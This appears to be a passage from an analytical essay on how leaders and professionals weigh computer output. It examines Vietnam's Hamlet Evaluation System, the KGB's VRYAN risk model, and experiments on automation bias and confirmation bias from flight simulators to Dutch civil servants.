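The official figure was about two-thirds of the population at the end of 1967. It fell to roughly 60% after the Tet Offensive and passed its earlier level before the end of 1968. Critics complained that HES had given no warning of the offensive, though a monthly survey of hamlets was poorly suited to predicting attacks on cities. Tunney had a more fundamental objection to the data, which he summed up as "garbage in, garbage out". Advisers left after twelve months, so their replacements started again with little training, and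 villagers had good reason to fear a foreign soldier who asked them about security.

### The case for the system

The system recorded a fall after Tet, which is evidence that it did more than reflect official optimism. Colby defended it in modest terms, telling colleagues that nobody considered HES "a precise thermometer", but that it was handy for seeing differences over time and between places.

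Some work in Washington bears him out. In October 1967 an interagency group reviewed the statistics in use and judged them "not adequate for the task". It recommended breaking the figures down by district, and the CIA did this with the nine HES security indicators. Between March and September, security had improved significantly in 33 districts and deteriorated significantly in 28. Totals for whole provinces and regions had barely changed, so anyone who looked only at them would have missed the decline in those 28 districts.

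Historians have been more critical. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, describes HES as a new kind of system that combined a population database with monthly surveys, and notes that it was highly controversial even then. Young thinks it did more to justify staying in Vietnam than to inform anyone about the war. Belcher argues, more unusually, that critics attacked the quality of the data but never doubted that the computer could produce an objective picture, while commanders planned as if that picture were accurate.

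Interviews by Pool's team count against both halves of that claim, at least for 1967. The team found "a noticeable prejudice against a machine record report" at the regional headquarters, which the Army called corps. Some staff there thought the war was not suited to "computerization". Only one of the four corps used HES much to manage its work, and elsewhere it mostly supplied material for briefings.

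### The computer that declared victory

Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* traces a well-known story back from a television documentary by Ken Burns and Lynn Novick, in which the military historian James Willbanks tells it as an "old apocryphal story". In 1967, officials feed a Pentagon computer the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and everything else they can count, and ask when they will win. The computer runs all weekend, and on Monday they find a single card that reads "You won in 1965."

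The most prominent printed version is in Colonel Harry Summers's study of American strategy, first published in 1981. It is set in 1969, when the Nixon administration takes office, and the computer returns the answer "You won in 1964!" in a moment. Summers called it a "bitter little story" told towards the end of the war, so it is older than his book, and someone may have printed it earlier.

There is no record that it happened. The two versions disagree about the president, the date of the victory and how long the machine took. Nextgov suggests that a real calculation could have given such a result, but offers no evidence of one. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* item of 27 October 1967, which reported that strategists wanted a "victory index" and that intelligence officials had met in secret and failed to produce one. The officials were probably the group that reviewed the war's statistics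 that month. Their report, dated 26 October, described a single "Dow Jones" index of the war as ideal but "not currently feasible".

### Would a paper table have done as well?

Nobody seems to have shown officials the same figures on a computer printout and in a typed table, so the evidence for a source effect is indirect. Most of it suggests the effect was small. Johnson was delighted with a booklet of simple charts, many of which, such as those on enemy dead and port capacity, had nothing to do with HES. Reporters questioned the figures on the day Komer praised the computer. Officers closer to the fighting tended to trust the reports less because they came from a machine. Belcher argues that the printed maps, which marked each hamlet with its letter, had a powerful "truth-effect" on officials and commanders, but he gives no example of anyone who changed their mind because of a map.

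The computer made it practical to keep a grade for every hamlet and compare it with the previous month's. Analysts used these comparisons to find the 28 districts that were getting worse. The computer probably also made it easier for officials in Saigon to notice when one adviser downgraded four hamlets, and to send cables about it.

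## The Soviet computer model of the risk of attack in the early 1980s

A decade after American officials in Vietnam used figures to look for progress, the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service, used a computer model to assess the risk of attack. The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advised the White House. The panel read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Censors blacked out many of the report's sources before its release, and the panel qualified much of its account of the model with "reportedly".

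Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack before the KGB began its search for signs of one. A CIA monograph (1997) traces this fear partly to their memory of the German invasion of 1941. In late 1980 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, reportedly said in a secret speech that the Communist Party had warned its spies not to overlook "the possibility of a US missile attack on our country". In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war. He made warning of a nuclear attack their top priority. The effort was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The American panel called both the operation and the computer model VRYAN, which adds the initial of the Russian word for "surprise".

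### A score with America at 100

According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, before the operation began, and had it running by 1979. It had told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The database held 40,000 items of information, each weighted to count for more or less in the result. No outsider has seen the list of items, which military and economic specialists reportedly based on the factors they thought decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

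The program set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The value calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The score was relative, so it could fall while the Soviet Union was growing stronger. If Soviet strength grew by 10% and American strength by 40%, a score of 60 would drop to 47.

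The Politburo reportedly received reports based on the model once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board's report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the words before this claim, so it is unclear who made it or how far the board believed it. The board found no sign that the military had tied the model to its operational plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

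### From weakness to attack

Some KGB officers had hoped that technological progress would gradually close the gap with the United States, but the model's falling score contradicted that hope. The model may have been roughly right about the military balance. American analysts ran simulations meant to approximate it, and the board concluded that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime goals.

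But Soviet leaders wanted to know whether the United States would attack, and the score measured only how far behind the Soviet Union was. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that an America with decisive superiority might be inclined to strike first, an assumption the score could not test. A weak Soviet economy and an American arms build-up would have lowered the score whether Reagan wanted a war or only a stronger position. A score of 45 therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a planned attack, even if all 40,000 inputs were correct.

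Andropov himself seems to have seen the difference between the two questions. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB conference, he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by Miles based largely on Eastern European archives, quotes the conversation from East German files.

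### Alarming reports on request

Operation RYAN also relied on KGB officers abroad. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a list of things to watch, including blood bank stocks, the places where officials made nuclear decisions, and the heads of churches and banks. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. This rule could have been useful, because repeated reports of nothing new are evidence that nobody is preparing an attack.

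In practice the London officers sent whatever fitted the list. One of them, Oleg Gordievsky, was secretly working for British intelligence. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote his description of "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment" in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Moscow required its officers to send alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

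According to the board, the London station reported a news story about a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on the list, and in March 1984 Moscow singled out the report for praise. That month the station chief also had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise. The station had found the story in a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports did not normally name their sources, so headquarters had little chance of knowing whether information came from a newspaper or an agent.

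Hospitals also need blood in peacetime, so an officer ordered to find blood drives would find some. Such a report was almost as likely without preparations for war as with them. The board writes that even innocuous items from public sources entered "the data base", but it doesn't say whether they affected the monthly score. There is therefore good evidence of the circle in the human reports, but its connection to the model is only a possibility.

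In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, discussed RYAN in Berlin with the East German secret police, the Stasi. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records his warning that a large number of indicators could deceive them. He said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not set off every sign on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs that were indispensable to a surprise attack. This was good reasoning, because observers who can see that the enemy has not taken an indispensable step need not fear an imminent attack.

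The final list still had 292 indicators, some about the White House parking lot. Schaefer and colleagues nevertheless find the full list more rational than the shorter version Gordievsky published. For example, RYAN's watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

### The dispute over the war scare

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and carried nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to judge how worried they were. It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on "a hair trigger".

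American intelligence agencies had said nearly the opposite in 1984, judging that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that statements to the contrary were propaganda. The board accused the analysts of explaining away facts that did not fit. Robert Gates, who headed the CIA's analysis in 1983, later wrote, "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf" (quoted in *Crying Wolf?*, the Wilson Center's overview of the dispute).

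Miles argues that the Soviet leadership never mistook Able Archer for a real attack. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. By his account, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member at the time, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Miles traces most accounts of a near-war back to Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram from 8 or 9 November that has not turned up in any archive.

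The later testimony of Soviet officials also has problems. Sergei Akhromeev, a senior general, dismissed Gordievsky's story in a 1991 interview and said, "War was not considered imminent." But the board had a report that in 1984 he had called war "imminent".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Miles has strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a nuclear strike in November 1983, but less evidence against the board's broader claim that some of them thought an American first strike was becoming more likely. Leaders could hold that belief for years and still recognise a military exercise.

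The sources also disagree about the computer. Miles describes RYAN in 1983 as a research project on the use of computers in intelligence, far from ready to guide a decision about war. A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been made. The board, however, describes a model that had been running since 1979. Gordievsky also mentioned a large computer model of the balance of forces, but according to Schaefer and colleagues, he said it was in the Ministry of Defence. There may have been two systems, one that scored the balance of power and another, still unfinished, that would process the indicators. Miles cites no Eastern document that records the scores, so the scores of 45 and 40 rest on the board's unnamed sources.

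### Whether the score changed anything

No published document connects a monthly score to an order. The Soviet navy began to shorten the launch times of its missile submarines in 1980 and 1981, and other forces followed, but the generals had reasons apart from the model. The board estimated that, by Soviet calculations, the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources credited the missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. The board called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear", and the KGB files that might clarify it remain closed.

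The score had fallen to 45 by 1984, yet the alarm faded in the second half of that year, which suggests that the score did not drive the fear. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow, who put him off with "a strong Russian expletive". The board's explanations for the change are that the expected attack had not come, that the search had probably found no concrete preparations, and that two of the most suspicious leaders were gone. The reports from abroad probably did raise confidence in the threat beyond what the evidence supported, at least for a while, but it is much harder to show that the model had the same effect.

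The board could only suspect that the computer added authority. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board thought a model presented as scientific might have appealed to them. This is plausible. An article that American officials circulated in November 1983 described a computerised Soviet method for measuring the balance of forces as "highly objective, empirically provable", which is an almost pure expression of mechanical objectivity. But Andropov had also heard the same bad news from human advisers, a group of technocrats who reportedly persuaded him that his country would keep falling behind in economic power and science.

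Other evidence of distrust is more direct. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted in 1985 that American warning computers had often mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and advised similar scepticism about Soviet machines. Mielke told Shapkin that agents "are, and remain, the most important factor". Shapkin warned the East Germans, from Soviet experience, that computer projects could fail before anyone used them. Wolf recorded this as Shapkin's advice, though Schaefer and colleagues attribute the remark to Wolf as a jibe at the Soviets.

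On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet satellite warning system showed a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, immediately judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his decision. Miles takes this as evidence that the military did not expect an attack. The officers also overruled a machine whose output matched their leaders' stated fear, which is the reverse of automation bias.

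There were doubters throughout the KGB, but rank and routine kept them from having much effect. According to the board, many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views. Two officers in London told their chief that Moscow was wrong about American plans, but the station kept sending reports. Civilian experts on America became gloomier in their assessments in early 1983, probably because they realised they were out of step with officials. In 1984 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed a cable telling Soviet ambassadors not to obstruct the intelligence services' work. None of these accounts mentions anyone giving way because of a number from the computer.

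## Experiments on automation bias, from flight simulators to West Point

Petrov and his superiors rejected a machine's false alarm, but nobody can rerun that night with a different officer, or with a human lookout in place of the satellites. Researchers can make similar comparisons in a laboratory by giving many people the same task, varying the adviser and counting the mistakes. Most of this work concerns automation bias, or over-reliance on machines.

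### A flight simulator with a faulty aid

The best-known early experiment appears in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times over the eight flights.

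Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers made it fail 12 times. Six times it gave no prompt when the student needed to act, and six times it gave an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission is following a machine's wrong instruction despite contradictory evidence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

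Yet the aid improved the students' scores overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, and the totals imply that they scored full marks on those six events.)

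So the students were right to use the aid, but they relied on it too much when better evidence was on the same screen. They did so even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

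### Looking at the other evidence

People who follow a wrong instruction may have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or they may never have looked. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that included both a computer's report and the gauge readings. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the first was normal and the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated accuracy of the computer and the gauges varied across them.

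On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students averaged 0.01. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. A similar study about a car gave an average of −0.01. The source effect therefore disappeared on average, although some individuals leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges. More closed-minded students tended to lean towards the computer, but the correlation was weak (0.26) and was the only significant one among the many personality traits Skitka tested.

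She concluded that the students in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they did not check the gauges. If this carries over to leaders, much depends on what their staff show them. A minister who sees only a model's conclusion is like a student who never looked at the gauges. Ministers have a much better chance of weighing the evidence sensibly if they see the conclusion alongside a conflicting report, with the track record of each.

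In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as those flying alone. The co-pilots shared the job of monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. The experiment recorded only the errors, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem and kept quiet would look the same as one who noticed nothing.

Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error helped students reject wrong instructions. They followed 2.59 of the six on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

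### Nine thousand people and a silhouette

In 2003, the US Patriot missile system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated identification of aircraft and partly to a practice of relying on its automated settings. For their own experiment, they gave a similar task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

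Participants had to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

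Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience using it. Among people with the lowest scores, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

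This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because a switch is not always a mistake. Someone who rarely switches avoids bad advice but also misses good corrections. Among people who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of switches rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which is a better sign that knowledge helps. The fall at the top of the curve also depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

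### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these 236 with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

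To measure mistakes, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

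On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate. Rejecting correct advice can be just as dangerous as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the computer's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

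The figure of about 45% probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so they should have received AI advice about 524 times. The study's percentages for cadets use 516 trials, which is close enough to suggest that they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Likewise, a cadet who answered wrongly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having correctly rejected bad advice, even though that cadet is in the same position as a leader whose mistaken view a machine has confirmed.

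The comparison of how often each group followed wrong advice holds up better. People could switch only when the AI contradicted them, and because the cadets were better at the task, wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled. But people who are good at a task also have more reason to stand by their answers. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and the gap remained.

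The researchers think West Point's training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, who were surveyed in 2022, and all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The researchers reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's knowledge of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept, because they also suggest that exposure to AI helps people use its advice well, and concede that three more years of exposure explain some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background.

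### Whether the adviser is a machine

The cadets cared much more about how thoroughly an adviser had been tested than about whether it was an AI or a human. They switched in 8.5% of rounds after advice from an extensively tested adviser and in 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. They switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advisers and 6.1% with human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This is sensible, since testing is much better evidence of an adviser's accuracy than the label "algorithm". The cadets were also more sceptical of machines than the public to begin with. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

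In the full sample of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found that a well-tested human adviser persuaded people most often. When the adviser was still in testing, though, an AI was more persuasive than a human. People may assume that even an unfinished machine is better than an untrained person.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested the effect of the label by giving more than 1,100 participants identical advice and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. In the main experiments, most participants expected an AI to do better than the average person at dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. On those tasks, more people adjusted their answers when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. For detecting sarcasm, 80% expected humans to do better, and the human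 label had more effect. People who used the advice changed their answers by similar amounts under either label.

In some settings, people weigh advice differently when it comes from a machine, but whether they trust it more or less depends on what they think machines are good at. A leader might trust a computer more to count an adversary's missiles than to judge the adversary's intentions.

### Crisis simulations with security professionals

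Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, has tested security professionals. In one simulation, a foreign government interferes in an election. Participants learned that the attackers were human hackers, hackers with AI tools, or a "strategic" AI program that ran the whole operation. According to the university's Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, almost 700 people from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part.

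Those who faced the strategic AI tended to hesitate, doubt their training and ask for more intelligence. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely instead took risks and acted against their training. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, warns that education also did less to make this group prudent. The AI in this simulation belonged to the attacker, so these reactions show how professionals respond to a threat from AI, which may differ from how they treat advice from AI.

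Two other simulations, with military and policy professionals, put the AI on the participants' own side. Participants hesitated and asked for more information when the AI had authority to make decisions. When it only supported their decisions, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI, according to the VCU Wilder School. Most tools that advise leaders are decision-support tools, so these results are a reason to expect modest effects.

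*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) describes an earlier pair of experiments that points to a different risk. Technical expertise helped participants judge how credible and useful an AI's input was. But when participants believed a human was also involved, this benefit shrank and they became willing to act on less information. That would be a mistake if the human had only passed on the machine's output.

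### When the machine agrees

Both aircraft experiments count people who change an answer after an adviser contradicts it. That measure doesn't capture how a confirming assessment affects a leader's confidence. Suppose an officer is 60% sure that an aircraft is hostile, and an AI also identifies it as hostile. The officer keeps the answer, and the experiment records no switch, whether the officer's confidence stays at 60% or jumps to 95%. That jump might decide whether the officer fires or waits for a second look.

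The participants' circumstances also differ from those of leaders. The cadets were about 22 years old and worked alone, under time pressure, on a question with a definite answer. A president or a general usually has more time, sees what staff choose to show them, and may have defended a position in public. Horowitz and Kahn justify surveying the public partly by noting that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. This is reasonable for their task, but it doesn't extend to deciding whether to go to war.

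Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured what the aircraft experiments left out. They gave 81 people short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard a recommendation from an AI symptom checker and answered again. The researchers had scripted half the recommendations to agree with the participant's choice and half to contradict it, whatever that choice was.

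| Recommendation | Changed diagnosis | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1.2% | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Contradicted | 45.7% | 4.42 | 4.34 |

Agreement raised average confidence by nearly a full point, while contradiction barely changed it. Counting only switches would miss the effect of agreement almost entirely.

The symptom checker was designed to agree with the participants, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. They did not know this, and they responded much as they might have to a real second opinion.

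Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also see confirmation bias in the gap between the two changes in confidence, but this interpretation is less certain. Participants who switched to the AI's diagnosis became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), which is reasonable if they thought the AI knew better. Those who kept their own diagnosis lost only 0.36 points, far less than people gained when the AI agreed with them, but they may have been the participants who trusted the AI least.

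The study cannot show whether a human adviser's agreement would have had the same effect, because every recommendation came from the AI. The researchers did test two voices for the AI. Participants rated one as more human-like, warmer and more trustworthy, but the two had indistinguishable effects on choices and confidence.

Agreement from a machine can mislead specialists too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI's figure matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

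## Dutch citizens and civil servants given advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that, unlike the symptom-checker experiment, compared an algorithmic adviser with a human one. They suspected that an algorithm's apparent neutrality makes people feel free to act on a prejudice.

### Which teacher should go?

Participants had to decide which of three teachers to let go. The researchers told some participants that the teachers' scores came from an algorithm and told others that they came from human experts. Participants also saw a written evaluation that conflicted with the lowest score. Anyone who still chose the lowest-scoring teacher had given the score more weight than the evaluation.

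| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,509 Dutch citizens (studies 1 and 2 together) | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants (study 3) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About one in nine citizens followed the algorithm. Over-reliance was much more common in Skitka's flight simulator, but the citizens, like the readers of her written scenarios, had the contrary evidence in front of them. Following the score wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a carefully designed score can be better evidence than a written opinion.

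The source effect among citizens was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If equal numbers of citizens saw each kind of adviser, the true effect could be anywhere from about −2.5 to +3.7 points. This range rules out a large source effect in this task, but people could still be a third more likely to follow a score when it comes from an algorithm.

The result may also depend on the task, as the effect of the AI label did in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Many people probably think judging a teacher takes some human understanding, so a minister might give more weight to an algorithm's advice about tax receipts.

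### The same low score for a different teacher

In study 2, which had 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the background of the teacher with the low score. As selective adherence predicts, more participants followed the score when the teacher belonged to the Moroccan-Dutch minority, which faces negative stereotypes in the Netherlands, than when the teacher was Dutch (12.3% versus 8.6%).

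The result is fairly fragile. If each version went to half the participants, the gap amounts to about 17 people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the predicted direction, about 3.5% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 5%, so the gap is significant on this one-sided test, which ignores gaps in the opposite direction. A two-sided test counts gaps in both directions, which doubles the probability to about 7%, so the result is no longer significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had a reason to use the one-sided test, because their theory predicted the direction. Still, a reader who would have been just as interested in the opposite result should treat the finding as suggestive.

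The gap could also understate how much more readily people follow advice that fits a stereotype they hold. Some participants presumably didn't hold this one, so a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher didn't confirm anything they believed, and including their answers makes the average gap smaller.

The central hypothesis was that an algorithm's apparent neutrality makes people feel free to act on a prejudice. If so, the gap between the two teachers should be wider when the score comes from an algorithm than when it comes from experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find a wider gap.

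They had little chance of finding one, though, because this kind of comparison, called an interaction test, needs far more people than a simple comparison of two groups. An even split would give four groups of 226 people, with only about 24 in each who followed the score. Even if the hypothesis were true in an extreme form, with a gap of 7.4 points for the algorithm and none for the experts (an average of the 3.7 points observed), a study of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test, the researchers would have needed about 2,100 participants, and for an effect half as large, more than 8,000.

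The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the null result counts against the hypothesis. A study like this will find no significant difference about 95% of the time if the algorithm adds nothing, and about half the time if the extreme form of the hypothesis is true. The null result is therefore roughly twice as probable without the effect as with it, and the ratio is closer to 1 for milder versions of the hypothesis. Anyone who found the hypothesis plausible beforehand should now find it only slightly less plausible.

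### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran study 3 with civil servants, shortly after a scandal that had made Dutch officials unusually alert to biased algorithms. Over many years, the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. It often demanded the whole allowance back over small paperwork errors, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

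From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the ones with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of their theory. Officials certainly relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, but it is harder to say whether they followed the scores more readily when the scores matched their own prejudices. A model that gives foreign applicants higher scores will cause more of them to be checked even if every official is impartial. And much of the harm came from the harsh repayment rules, which would have ruined families however the authority had picked them.

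In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's lawyers, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. A fraud team's investigation of a childminding agency had brought those parents to the authority's attention, so Palmen was disagreeing with her managers more than with a computer. Sam Adams had been in much the same position at the CIA fifty years earlier.

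### Civil servants after the scandal

The civil servants in study 3 followed the algorithm in 4.8% of cases and the experts in 8.6%. With an even split, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 times. So the source of the advice did make a difference, but it was the human experts they were more likely to follow. The civil servants also showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms.

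This explanation is plausible and accounts for both results. But study 3 differed from study 2 in its participants as well as its date, and nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal. Perhaps they had always been more careful than the general public. Discrimination by officials was in the news, so they may also have guessed the purpose of a question about a Moroccan-Dutch teacher and answered accordingly.

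The lack of selective adherence among the civil servants is also weaker evidence than it seems, because so few of them followed any low score. If they had been biased in the same proportion as the citizens, the gap between the two teachers would have been about 2.4 points, and a study of this size would have failed to detect it roughly half the time.

If the scandal did cause the change, people's trust in algorithms can shift quite quickly after a public failure. A leader's staff might be sceptical of a model one year and defer to it a few years later, when the failure has faded from memory. An official who has learned to distrust all algorithms will reject useful warnings along with the prejudiced ones.

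### Police officers and escape routes

The teacher experiments used a stereotype as a proxy for what participants already believed, while Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) used professional knowledge in *‘Just like I thought’*. They asked Dutch police officers to imagine a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case an AI system had predicted the suspects' escape routes, and officers had to choose between two places to intercept them. The system was a mock-up of one the Dutch police were developing.

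The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place most officers would prefer. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by motorway in a fast car. The AI then recommended either the place by the motorway or the other one, with or without a short reason. In total, 124 officers rated their trust in 294 recommendations from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Trust without a reason | Trust with a reason |
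|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their own judgment, by about 0.38 points in the statistical model. The reasons made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already thinks, and less prone to automation bias.

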